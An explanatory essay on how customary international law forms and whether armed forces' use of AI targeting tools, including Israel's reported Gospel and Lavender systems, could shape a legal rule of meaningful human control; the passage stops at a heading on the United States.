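# How military use of AI in targeting could shape customary law on human control

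## How does a practice become law that binds all states?

Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept that the law requires or permits what they do. Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that join it, a customary rule binds every state, with a narrow exception for a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming.

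Much of international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how armed forces fight and whom they may attack, is customary. Every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949, but several military powers have stayed out of later IHL treaties. Custom supplies many of the rules that the Conventions lack and that those powers have not accepted by treaty.

Armed forces have used artificial intelligence to find, select and strike targets in Gaza, Ukraine, Iran and elsewhere. No treaty specifically covers this use, and the states negotiating on autonomous weapons in Geneva have not decided whether any agreement will be legally binding. Many governments and campaigners hold that people must keep control over decisions to use force. A customary rule to that effect would bind even states that refuse to sign a treaty. But what armed forces do with AI might also prevent such a rule from forming,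 or loosen the rules that already exist. To tell which is happening, we need to know how lawyers decide that a custom exists.

### Practice, and acceptance as law

The Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, lists "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law" as a source of law in Article 38(1)(b). Lawyers read two elements into that phrase. State practice is what states do and say in their official capacity, and *opinio juris* is their acceptance that the law requires or permits the practice.

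The fullest official guide to proving them is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The Commission (ILC) is a UN body of legal experts whose job is to codify and develop international law. Its conclusions are not binding, but it based them on the approach states and courts already took.

Neither practice nor acceptance as law is enough alone. Practice that states do not accept as law is only usage. For example, governments routinely roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but nobody thinks the law requires it. A belief about the law that no practice supports is, in the Commission's phrase, "mere aspiration". The Commission also requires each element to be established separately, so a lawyer cannot infer that states feel bound by a practice just because it is common. The same document may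 be evidence of both, such as a judgment in which a national court acts in a certain way and explains that international law requires it.

States can accept a practice as law because they believe the law requires it or because they believe the law entitles them to it, and a custom can grow from either belief. Widespread use of a weapon by states that openly claim a legal right to use it could therefore help establish a rule permitting it.

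### What counts as evidence

The International Law Commission counts words as well as physical acts as practice. Legislation, court judgments, diplomatic protests and conduct in treaty negotiations all qualify. So does operational conduct "on the ground", and the Commission's examples include battlefield activity and the deployment of certain weapons. No form automatically outranks the others.

Companies and armed groups cannot create customary law, so a software contractor's terms of use matter only if states endorse them or react to them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation with a mandate to promote IHL, cannot create it either, although its appeals may prompt states to take positions that do count. Practice must also be known to other states. The Commission found it difficult to see how confidential conduct, such as a secret targeting programme,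 could contribute to a custom before other states learned of it. This is a difficulty for military AI because so much of its use is classified.

Inaction can be practice too, but only if it is deliberate. A state that has no autonomous weapons because it cannot afford them is not deliberately abstaining. Where a state's conduct varies, the Commission considers all of it together and may give it less weight. If a government's diplomats call for limits that its army ignores in the field, its conduct is weaker evidence for either side.

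The clearest evidence that a state accepts a practice as law is a public statement that international law permits, prohibits or requires something. Military manuals, published opinions of government lawyers, diplomatic correspondence, court decisions and conduct around UN resolutions can also be evidence. The Commission gives considered statements more weight than casual ones, and treats practice that disadvantages the state following it as more likely to reflect a sense of legal duty. In its view, a state does not show belief in a customary rule merely by obeying a treaty it has joined, or by acting from convenience or political calculation. If an army keeps an officer in charge of every strike because its generals think this prudent, that policy adds nothing to a customary duty unless the government also says the law requires it.

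A UN resolution can be evidence of what states think the law is, particularly when its text purports to declare existing law, but adopting it cannot by itself create custom, however many states vote for it. The wording, the explanations of vote and the size of the majority all affect how strong the evidence is. Negative votes and abstentions count as evidence that states do not accept the rule as law.

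States rarely protest everything they dislike, so their silence does not always mean consent. The ILC treats silence as evidence of acceptance only under two conditions. First, the circumstances must have called for a reaction, typically because the practice harmed the silent state's own interests. Second, the state must have known of the practice and had enough time and ability to respond. If a government learned only last month, from a newspaper, that another army uses a certain targeting program, its silence is not evidence that it accepts the practice.

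### How widespread, and how uniform

The leading case on how much practice it takes to create customary law is *North Sea Continental Shelf* (International Court of Justice, 1969). West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands over how to divide the continental shelf under the North Sea. Denmark and the Netherlands favoured equidistance, which draws the boundary so that every point on it is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. A 1958 convention contained that method, but West Germany was not bound by the convention, so its neighbours had to argue, among other things, that equidistance had become customary law. The Court rejected that argument by 11 votes to 6 (Refworld, *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*).

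The test the Court set has governed the field since. State practice must be "both extensive and virtually uniform", must include the practice of states whose interests the rule specially affects, and must show a general recognition that a legal obligation is involved. The parties had cited some fifteen boundaries that followed equidistance. The Court thought these a very small proportion of the boundaries the world would need, but its main objection was that they did not show a belief in a legal obligation. Over half of the states concerned were, or soon became, parties to the convention and were presumably applying it. There was "not a shred of evidence" that the rest thought themselves legally bound, since a state might choose equidistance for other reasons, such as convenience. The Court added that even many more examples would not have been enough without that belief.

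The length of time mattered less. The convention had been in force for under five years, and the Court held that a short period does not in itself prevent a customary rule from forming. The ILC followed the Court in requiring no particular duration, but it rejects "instant custom" because some time must pass for a practice to become general.

Almost all of the fifteen boundaries also ran between states facing each other across water, whereas Germany and its neighbours sat side by side on one coast. The Court thought the two situations too different for boundaries of one type to serve as precedent for the other.

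The ILC reads "virtually uniform" as substantially, not perfectly, uniform. It sets no required number of states, but the practice must be widespread and representative of different regions and interests. If states' conduct varies so much that no pattern emerges, it cannot support a rule. In the *Fisheries* case of 1951, the ICJ declined to recognise a ten-mile limit for the closing lines of bays because some states used it and others used different limits.

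### When a breach supports the rule

Uniform practice is hard to show in war because belligerents break the rules so often. The ICJ faced a similar difficulty in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, which concerned US use of force and support for the Contra rebels. A reservation in the US acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction kept the Court from applying the main multilateral treaties, so it had to decide whether customary law also banned the use of force. States use force against each other fairly often, which made it harder to show that such a rule existed.

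In paragraph 186 of its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a customary rule does not require perfectly consistent practice. It is enough that states generally follow the rule and generally treat inconsistent conduct as a breach, not as a sign of a new rule. The Court added that when a state appears to violate a recognised rule but defends itself by invoking an exception or justification contained in the rule, its attitude serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the defence succeeds.

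If an air force destroys a school and its government replies that fighters were using the building as a command post, the government is relying on the rule that protects schools unless they are used for military purposes. It may be wrong on the facts, or lying, but it has accepted the rule. If it instead replied that armies are free to bomb schools, it would be claiming a different rule, and the reactions of other states would matter a great deal. Later in the same judgment, the Court accepted that a state's reliance on a novel right could tend towards changing the custom if other states shared its view in principle.

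This doctrine applies only to rules that states already recognise, because a government can only excuse itself under a norm whose existence it admits. It works well for the ban on attacking civilians. But when a rule is still taking shape, a state that acts against it and sees no need to explain itself does not confirm it. The Court also did not think declarations were enough. Two paragraphs earlier in the judgment, it held that even where both parties agreed on the content of a custom, it had to satisfy itself that practice confirmed their view.

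### Conduct first, or statements first

Critics have long complained that the Court in *Nicaragua* relied mostly on UN resolutions rather than a close examination of practice. Anthea Roberts (2001), in *Traditional and Modern Approaches to Customary International Law*, used the contrast between *North Sea* and *Nicaragua* to describe two ways of finding custom. Traditional custom, for which *North Sea* is the model, starts with instances of conduct and infers a rule from them, using *opinio juris* to separate law from habit. Modern custom starts with general statements of a rule, in treaties and General Assembly declarations, and then looks for practice that supports them. It can form much faster, and it is common in human rights law, where rules have high moral content and actual conduct is often bad.

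If only conduct counts, the law tends to endorse whatever powerful states do, while a law based only on statements may contain rules that no army follows. Roberts wanted to reconcile the two approaches by seeking the interpretation that best fits past practice while also giving weight to the principles at stake. The ILC's stricter approach lets an inquiry begin with a text that expresses a widespread legal conviction, but still requires matching practice. The ILC notes that states and courts have not adopted theories that drop either element.

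Lawyers have tended to rely on statements and manuals as evidence of customary IHL because battlefield conduct is hard to use. Most IHL rules are prohibitions, and obeying a prohibition leaves little evidence, since nobody records the hospitals an army did not shell. Visible conduct is hard to interpret from outside because a ruined building does not show what the commander knew or intended. Much other conduct is secret. And if lawyers inferred the rules from battlefield conduct alone, frequent violations would count against the rules that victims most need. A military manual avoids some of these problems. It is a considered document in which a state tells its own troops what they may and may not do, often with reasons.

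The most influential product of this method is the ICRC's 2005 study of customary IHL. The ICRC (1995) planned to collect belligerents' conduct and instructions, legislation, leaders' statements, diplomatic reactions, manuals and resolutions. According to *Twenty years on* (Maritano, 2025), researchers reported on nearly fifty countries, the team searched the ICRC's archives on nearly forty armed conflicts, and the ICRC collected practice from more than 150 countries in all. The study identified 161 rules and found that 135 of them applied both in wars between states and in conflicts involving armed groups, where treaty law is sparse.

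Courts, including the ICJ, regularly invoke the study, and it informs military manuals, according to Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung (2025), which also calls customary IHL itself contested. The manuals' use of the study is somewhat circular, since earlier manuals are among its main evidence. The sharpest objection came from two senior US government lawyers, John Bellinger and William Haynes, who complained in comments published in 2007 that the study relied too much on written material and too little on what armed forces did in operations. This dispute is an example of the contrast Roberts draws, and it matters for AI because a lawyer who starts from speeches and votes will find support for human control sooner than one who starts from strikes.

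### The rules on choosing targets

Three principles of IHL already govern every decision to attack, whatever technology the attacker uses. Additional Protocol I of 1977 sets them out, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, so for them the principles apply as custom. The United States and Israel accept this in general, though they dispute some of the Protocol's details.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Whether a person or object may be attacked can depend on the circumstances. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a house becomes one only when its location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Civilians lose their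 protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, and a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected at that moment. An attack can also be unlawful because it is indiscriminate, for instance when the attacker uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective.

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The law judges the decision on the information available to the commander beforehand, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a violation, and a reckless decision can be a violation even if few civilians are harmed. There is no agreed formula for weighing civilian lives against military gains. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable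 commander would have concluded.

Precautions are duties of care that apply before and during an attack. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is unlawful, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practicable at the time, taking military considerations into account. Because this standard is flexible, what competent armies ordinarily do to check a target will influence what courts and military lawyers expect in later attacks.

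### Two kinds of AI system

Public debate often confuses two technologies that raise different legal questions. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and it strikes when what they detect matches a general "target profile". It need not contain AI. Landmines fit the definition, as do shipboard guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they detect a target. The definition excludes missiles that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has chosen.

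A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, or analyses data about them, but does not fire weapons. A person formally decides on the strike. The ICRC leaves such systems out of its paper on autonomous weapons and treats them separately.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support software differ in when a human exercises judgement, and about what. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will set it off, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that the user must assess in advance the lawfulness of every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period of its operation, and that this is possible only under tight limits on targets, place and time. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an "attack" with such a weapon begins. An officer who uses decision-support software approves a particular target, so the precautions apply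 to that decision in the ordinary way. It is uncertain how much the officer knows about the reasons for the recommendation, and how much checking takes place before approval.

The difference between programs that recommend targets and weapons that choose their own also affects which events count as precedents for custom. The ILC requires comparable conduct, and in *North Sea* the ICJ set aside boundaries that resembled the disputed one much more than a ranked list of targets resembles a self-firing gun. Strikes that officers approved on a program's advice, however many there are, therefore do not automatically count as practice on weapons that choose their own targets. The argument for counting them is stronger when the approval was more perfunctory, but outsiders can seldom tell how perfunctory it was.

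## What would a customary rule of human control actually require?

A customary rule has to be definite enough for states to obey or break. Many governments agree that people must keep control over the use of force, but they disagree about what control involves. For example, they may differ on whether a warship's guns are under human control when they fire automatically at an incoming missile. Until states settle what the rule requires, nobody can tell which military operations support it and which contradict it.

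### From a campaign phrase to diplomatic language

The idea is most often called "meaningful human control". The term entered the debate through *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. The group shares its name with the provision of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review the legality of new weapons.

Article 36 was responding to an apparent contradiction in British policy. A minister had told parliament that weapons would "always be under human control", but in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had published doctrine describing an unmanned aircraft that fired based on its own sensors, without a person's authorisation. The ministry concluded that this would be "entirely legal" if the control system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 replied that a person always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so promising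 human control without defining it rules out very little.

The group asked instead for meaningful control over each individual attack. Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target area, why a particular target was proposed, and the effects of striking it. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome. One attack could include several targets, but one launch could not cover several attacks that each needed fresh deliberation.

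The phrase "meaningful human control" spread after a 2014 meeting of experts in Geneva, often without the words "individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the shortened phrase could mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, or individual attacks.

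In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof compared four definitions then in use. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, enough information to ensure that the action was lawful, and proper testing and training. A commander who sent out a well-tested weapon to find its own targets could meet the think tank's definition but could hardly meet the campaigners'. The advocacy group Article 36 had by then added predictable and transparent technology to its list, while the ICRC stressed limits on targets, area and duration.

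The United States speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than human control. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Pentagon policy required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise that judgment. "Appropriate" allows the level to vary with the weapon and the situation, and a commander can exercise judgment before launch and then leave the choice of target to the weapon. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, observed that "control" is more likely than "judgment" to give a person the power to reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack. Israel also preferred "judgment", and argued that the design, testing and deployment of weapons already included it.

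UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* records Britain's formula as "context-appropriate human involvement". Diplomacy now centres on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems, in which states negotiate in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

### Four candidate rules

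These phrases are compatible with at least four rules. From least to most restrictive of autonomous weapons, they are a responsibility rule, a judgement rule, a review rule and a ban.

Under the responsibility rule, people and states remain responsible for every use of force, whatever a machine contributed. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft on which states had provisionally agreed, includes the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. A state would breach the rule if it rejected a claim over a bombed market because software had picked the target, or if it fielded weapons outside any chain of command. Merely using a weapon that chose its own targets would not breach the rule. The rule covers decision-support systems as fully as autonomous weapons.

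A rule that a human remains responsible may also leave courts with no individual to convict. Crootof describes an operator who makes an informed decision to deploy a well-tested weapon, which then acts unpredictably and causes a serious violation of IHL. Nobody acted wilfully, so in Crootof's view nobody is guilty under international criminal law, though the state may still be held responsible for the harm.

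Under the judgement rule, people must exercise judgement and control suited to the circumstances. That could mean approving every strike in a city but only setting the limits of an operation on the open sea. In the rolling text, states provisionally agreed that such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and listed ways to achieve it:

- a human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command
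- the operation has limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements
- the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention
- people can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys or neutralises itself
- the weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The draft says states "should" take these measures, but it uses stronger language elsewhere. For example, it prohibits outright the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the draft did not make clear that a weapon without human control was unlawful. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the GGE's final report of September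 2026 kept human control and judgment but dropped the references to predictability and explainability.

A commander would breach the judgement rule by sending a munition to search for and attack trucks over a town for a whole day without considering who else drives trucks there. The commander would probably comply if the same munition searched only for military radars, for an hour, over empty desert. Many cases lie between these, and the rule has no fixed answer for them.

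The GGE's wording covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without intervention, but the underlying idea could also apply to decision-support systems. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that armed forces need context-appropriate judgement and control over these systems too. They want people to keep the authority to question or override a recommendation, and they consider systems ill-suited to military decisions if nobody can interrogate their reasoning. This is a proposal for complying with IHL and does not describe what states have accepted.

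Under the review rule, a person examines each target, or at least each attack, before the strike. Specialists call this keeping a human "in the loop". A human "on the loop" supervises the weapon and can veto its actions, while a weapon with a human "off the loop" runs on its programming alone. A state that launched a weapon to find its own targets would breach a strict review rule, however accurate the weapon was.

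The review rule also covers decision-support systems, but how far depends on what counts as review. Suppose an officer approves forty targets that a program has proposed without opening any of the files. Article 36 would find a breach, because the officer does not know why the program proposed them. Crootof describes a poorly trained person who pushes a button whenever a red light comes on as a "human rubber stamp". But Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, attach importance to the formal ability to say no, even if the officer usually defers to the machine. On that view, the forty approvals involve enough human choice. Whether much of current targeting complies with the rule depends on which view is correct.

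A strict review rule would also outlaw weapons that armed forces have long used. Crootof quotes the Center for a New American Security's remark that people have fired without perfect knowledge of the target area "since at least the invention of the catapult". Automatic missile defences work because they can react before anyone notices the threat. A workable review rule would therefore have to exempt such defences or accept a power of veto in place of prior approval.

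The ban would prohibit autonomous weapons altogether. Human Rights Watch wants it to cover development and production as well as use. A state would breach it by using such a weapon even if the weapon destroyed only tanks and harmed no civilians. Read literally, the ban would cover landmines and the missile defences of many warships. Human Rights Watch avoids this by limiting the ban to weapons that select and engage targets without *meaningful* human control, so its scope still depends on the disputed phrase.

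The ICRC proposes a new treaty with a narrower prohibition. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

The ban is the strongest of the four rules for autonomous weapons but the weakest for decision-support systems. Neither version covers those systems, because a person formally decides on each strike. An army could comply with a total ban on autonomous weapons while its officers approved hundreds of computer-generated targets a day.

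### Does existing law already require human control?

Some lawyers argue that no new custom is necessary because IHL already requires human control. If they are right, a strike without such control breaches an established rule. Otherwise, it could be evidence against a rule that is still forming.

The ICRC argues that people must determine for themselves whether an attack is lawful, because the law applies to people. States and armed groups act only through human beings, and some duties apply to those human beings directly, such as the duties of precaution, which bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the ICRC's view, the need for people to judge lawfulness is clearest where a target's status can change within seconds. They can give technical tasks to machines but remain accountable for that judgement.

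*What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, a 2018 post for the European Society of International Law, treats control as inherent in the law on the use of force, so that states need only determine the "legally required level". It argues that if the law obliges operators to make all targeting decisions, it also obliges programmers not to build a weapon that can make them. The post cites the African Group of states, which told the GGE that human control was a legal standard and not a matter of goodwill.

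Opponents reply that IHL regulates the outcome of an attack, not who or what makes the decisions. Commanders may already rely on scouts, radar or satellite images to verify targets. On this view, a commander who relies on a machine that verifies targets better than any scout has done what the law requires. Britain's 2011 doctrine followed similar reasoning, and the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argued in a 2020 article that IHL does not require direct human control. Some scholars hold that the law could oblige armies to use autonomous weapons if those weapons spared more civilians than soldiers do.

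Article 36, an NGO that supports meaningful human control, acknowledged in 2013 that existing rules did not explicitly require it over individual attacks. Shany and Shereshevsky, who also support human control, had difficulty finding an IHL rule that explicitly demands it. The drafting history in Geneva also gives little support to the view that human control is already required by law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2026) records that the GGE's chair moved human judgement and control from the part of the draft on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. A chair's edit is weak evidence of what states believe, but it suggests that they had not agreed to treat the requirement as existing law.

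The opponents' reply goes too far if it means that only results matter. Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected, so someone must have formed an expectation before the weapon struck. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing what objects could trigger it, and this would hold even if the weapon happened to hit only tanks. But neither point requires a person to make the assessment at the last moment or separately for each target. The "already law" argument therefore supports the responsibility rule and much of the judgement rule, but it does not establish a review rule or a general ban.

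### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky offer a different legal basis, which would hold even if autonomous weapons followed IHL as well as soldiers or better. They argue that IHL permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but never obliges them to. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed and holding up his trousers, whereas an autonomous weapon would have fired. In their view, such weapons could turn this permission into constant force against every lawful target, and would remove any hope that the enemy might relent.

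Shany and Shereshevsky consider two ways to turn this into law. One is the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that protects people under "the laws of humanity" in cases treaties don't cover. They see risks in relying on it. Important states could reject the result, as largely happened when the ICRC used general principles in 2009 to argue for a duty to use the least harmful means against some lawful targets. Other lawyers could use the same method to stretch the principle of military necessity and justify more violence.

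Shany and Shereshevsky prefer human rights law. In a 2019 comment on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, wrote that states should not put into operation autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless their use conforms to that right. Human rights law normally gives way to IHL on the battlefield, but Shany and Shereshevsky argue that IHL does not address this aspect of human dignity, so the two do not conflict.

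They acknowledge weaknesses in the argument. The Committee raised difficult questions without answering them, and states may not accept the argument. If machines complied with IHL much better than people, that could outweigh the objection, and a weapon that could imitate mercy would weaken it. The objection also raises a problem for ordinary long-range weapons, because a gunner who fires at map coordinates cannot see the people he might spare, although his side did choose those coordinates. As an argument about custom, the case is incomplete, because it interprets principles and does not show a general practice that states accept as law. At most it supports a light version of the review rule, with a person able to intervene, and only for autonomous weapons. An officer can still refuse a program's recommendation, so they think the argument does not extend to decision-support systems.

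### Is the phrase too vague to become law?

By 2016 so few states opposed "meaningful human control" that some writers thought it was already a customary norm. Crootof objected that states had agreed on the phrase but not on what it required. Crootof imagines three states. State X requires informed human approval of each action by a weapon, State Y accepts human supervision with a veto, and State Z thinks the original programming gives enough control. All three could endorse the same sentence at the United Nations. But State Z's version would give no guidance, because people program every such weapon and the rule would exclude almost none of them.

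Crootof thinks the principle can be useful even though it is vague. States often agree on a broad principle first and argue about its content later, as they did with the right to life. IHL already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, but lawyers disagree about what that covers. Campaigners argued that this rule made anti-personnel mines unlawful, while the United States answered that mines that destroy or deactivate themselves were not inherently unlawful. The rules on "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm are no more exact, but they are still accepted as law.

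The comparison with proportionality is limited. Lawyers agree on what an attacker must compare when judging proportionality, though they disagree about when the harm becomes excessive. With human control, they disagree about what a person must control, which person it must be, and whether control at the design stage is enough. "Meaningful human control" is closer to a shared name for several rules than to a single rule. The ICJ faced a related problem in *North Sea*, where it doubted whether a treaty provision could generate a general rule because States disagreed so much about the meaning of the "special circumstances" that displaced equidistance.

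A state's support for "meaningful human control" is poor evidence that it accepts the review rule, since it may hold State Z's view. It is better evidence for what nearly all the versions require, that people stay responsible and that someone makes a legal judgement before activating a weapon. The GGE's list of measures has narrowed the range of views since 2016. A government that accepts legal assessment by a human, limits on time and area, and a means of deactivation can no longer easily maintain that programming is enough.

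Crootof also proposes that no definition of control should protect civilians or soldiers less than the existing targeting rules do. For example, a piloted bomber may give a commander more direct control than a precision-guided munition, but the munition may kill fewer civilians. Requiring the bomber for the sake of human control would defeat the purpose of IHL.

States can write precise rules about control into treaties. Human Rights Watch points to a 1907 Hague convention that prohibited unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. An equally precise rule for reviewing targets might set a minimum time for each one or list what an officer must see before approving a strike. Custom seldom produces such numbers, as the failure of the ten-mile limit in *Fisheries* suggests. A customary rule of human control would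 more likely be a flexible standard, like the duty to take "feasible" precautions. Crootof expected state practice to define the standard, so the care that armies take when they check a machine's targets would help determine how much control the rule required.

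## How have armed forces used AI to choose targets?

Recent military operations matter if the care that armies take in reviewing a machine's proposals helps to define human control. Most of the public record concerns the armed forces of Israel, the United States, Ukraine and Russia. They use AI software at different points in the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. In the best-documented cases, a program found or ranked targets and a person approved the strikes. There is much less evidence of weapons choosing their own targets in combat.

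Officials readily disclose that they use AI and how many targets they have hit, but they say little about how anyone checked those targets. Public information about the checking comes mainly from journalists citing anonymous soldiers. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reviewed the public reports up to September 2024. They found it hard to tell which techniques a system used or what part it played in a particular strike, and treat the reports as signs of a trend.

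### Israel in Gaza

Israel used AI to propose targets in its eleven-day war with Hamas in May 2021, which representatives of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called the first AI war. It did so on a far larger scale after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240. Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed four digital tools that the IDF used in Gaza. Three of them, the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, helped the army choose and time its strikes, and the fourth tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of the north.

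The Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack. The most detailed account of it is a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted. The newspaper spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of whom were anonymous because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without approval. Hundreds of algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for patterns. One algorithm learned to recognise a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. The software then produces the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other targets. An intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank" for later strikes.

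Israeli officials have publicised the increase in the number of targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day. On 2 November 2023 the IDF announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in all by mid-December. These totals do not show how many of the targets analysts would have found without the software.

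Lavender is a program that marks people as potential targets. Abraham (2024) revealed it in *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers he did not name. The program learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they matched. According to the Post, being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raised a person's score, as did frequent changes of address or phone number.

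People set the score at which someone became a target, and they changed it. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the army lowered the threshold on days when it didn't have enough targets. When the army defined a Hamas operative broadly, the list included police officers and civil defence workers. At its peak, the list had 37,000 names.

The officers said that the army at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that the program had identified membership of Hamas correctly in 90 per cent of cases. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. The officers said that from then on they were to treat a listing much like an order, without examining the intelligence behind it. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly listed.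 The true number could be higher, because a lower threshold normally produces more mistakes, and because a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included some civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives.

The officers said the only remaining check on suspected junior militants was whether the target was a man. The army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake, since the armed groups had no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, handled dozens a day, and said he added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". An assessment of the expected civilian harm followed this check. Confirming that the target was a man could not catch what B. called the most common error, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

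The Where's Daddy system tracks approved targets and alerts a targeting officer when one of them enters his family home, which the officer then marks for bombing. In *‘Lavender’* (2024), Transcend Media Service's English reprint of Abraham's investigation, one officer says he added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. On several occasions the army bombed a house after the target had left, because nobody had verified in real time that he was there.

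The IDF rejects much of this. It told Abraham that its systems merely assist officers and that an analyst must independently examine every target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF's description of Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". An intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. B.'s account is consistent with an officer signing off on every target but contradicts the claim that an analyst examined each one independently.

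Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the account of Abraham's unnamed sources. The Post, however, reported a similar decline in checking, with more variation between cases. Vetting a target from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army began requiring only one piece of human-derived intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another source said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

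*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Post's investigation in concluding that early reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect". The investigation only partly supports this conclusion, because it found cases with even less checking than B. described. Together, the two investigations suggest that review ranged from several hours to none, and that the army relaxed it in the first weeks of the war. Neither establishes how many strikes followed each kind of review.

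### What twenty seconds a name adds up to

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one person. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the IDF's target centre around the clock early in the war, so the table also shows the work divided among 300 people.

| Time spent on each name | Total for 37,000 names | Share of each of 300 reviewers |
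|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (B.'s estimate) | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes (the Post's minimum) | 1,850 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 123 hours |
| 5 hours (the Post's maximum) | 185,000 hours | 617 hours |

At B.'s pace, a small team could have approved the whole list in a few days. A longer review might also have been possible. At an hour per name, 300 reviewers would each have needed about ten twelve-hour shifts. The reviewers also had to vet the Gospel's buildings, and the list kept changing, so the army may not have had the time. But the calculation suggests that the length of the list alone did not limit reviews to 20 seconds per name.

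The calculation does not show that the army reviewed 37,000 people in 206 hours. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate for one step, and it applies to suspected junior militants. The 37,000 names were the peak of a list that grew and shrank as the threshold changed. The army probably reviewed some people on the list for much longer and others not at all, and being listed did not always lead to a strike.

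### The United States and Maven

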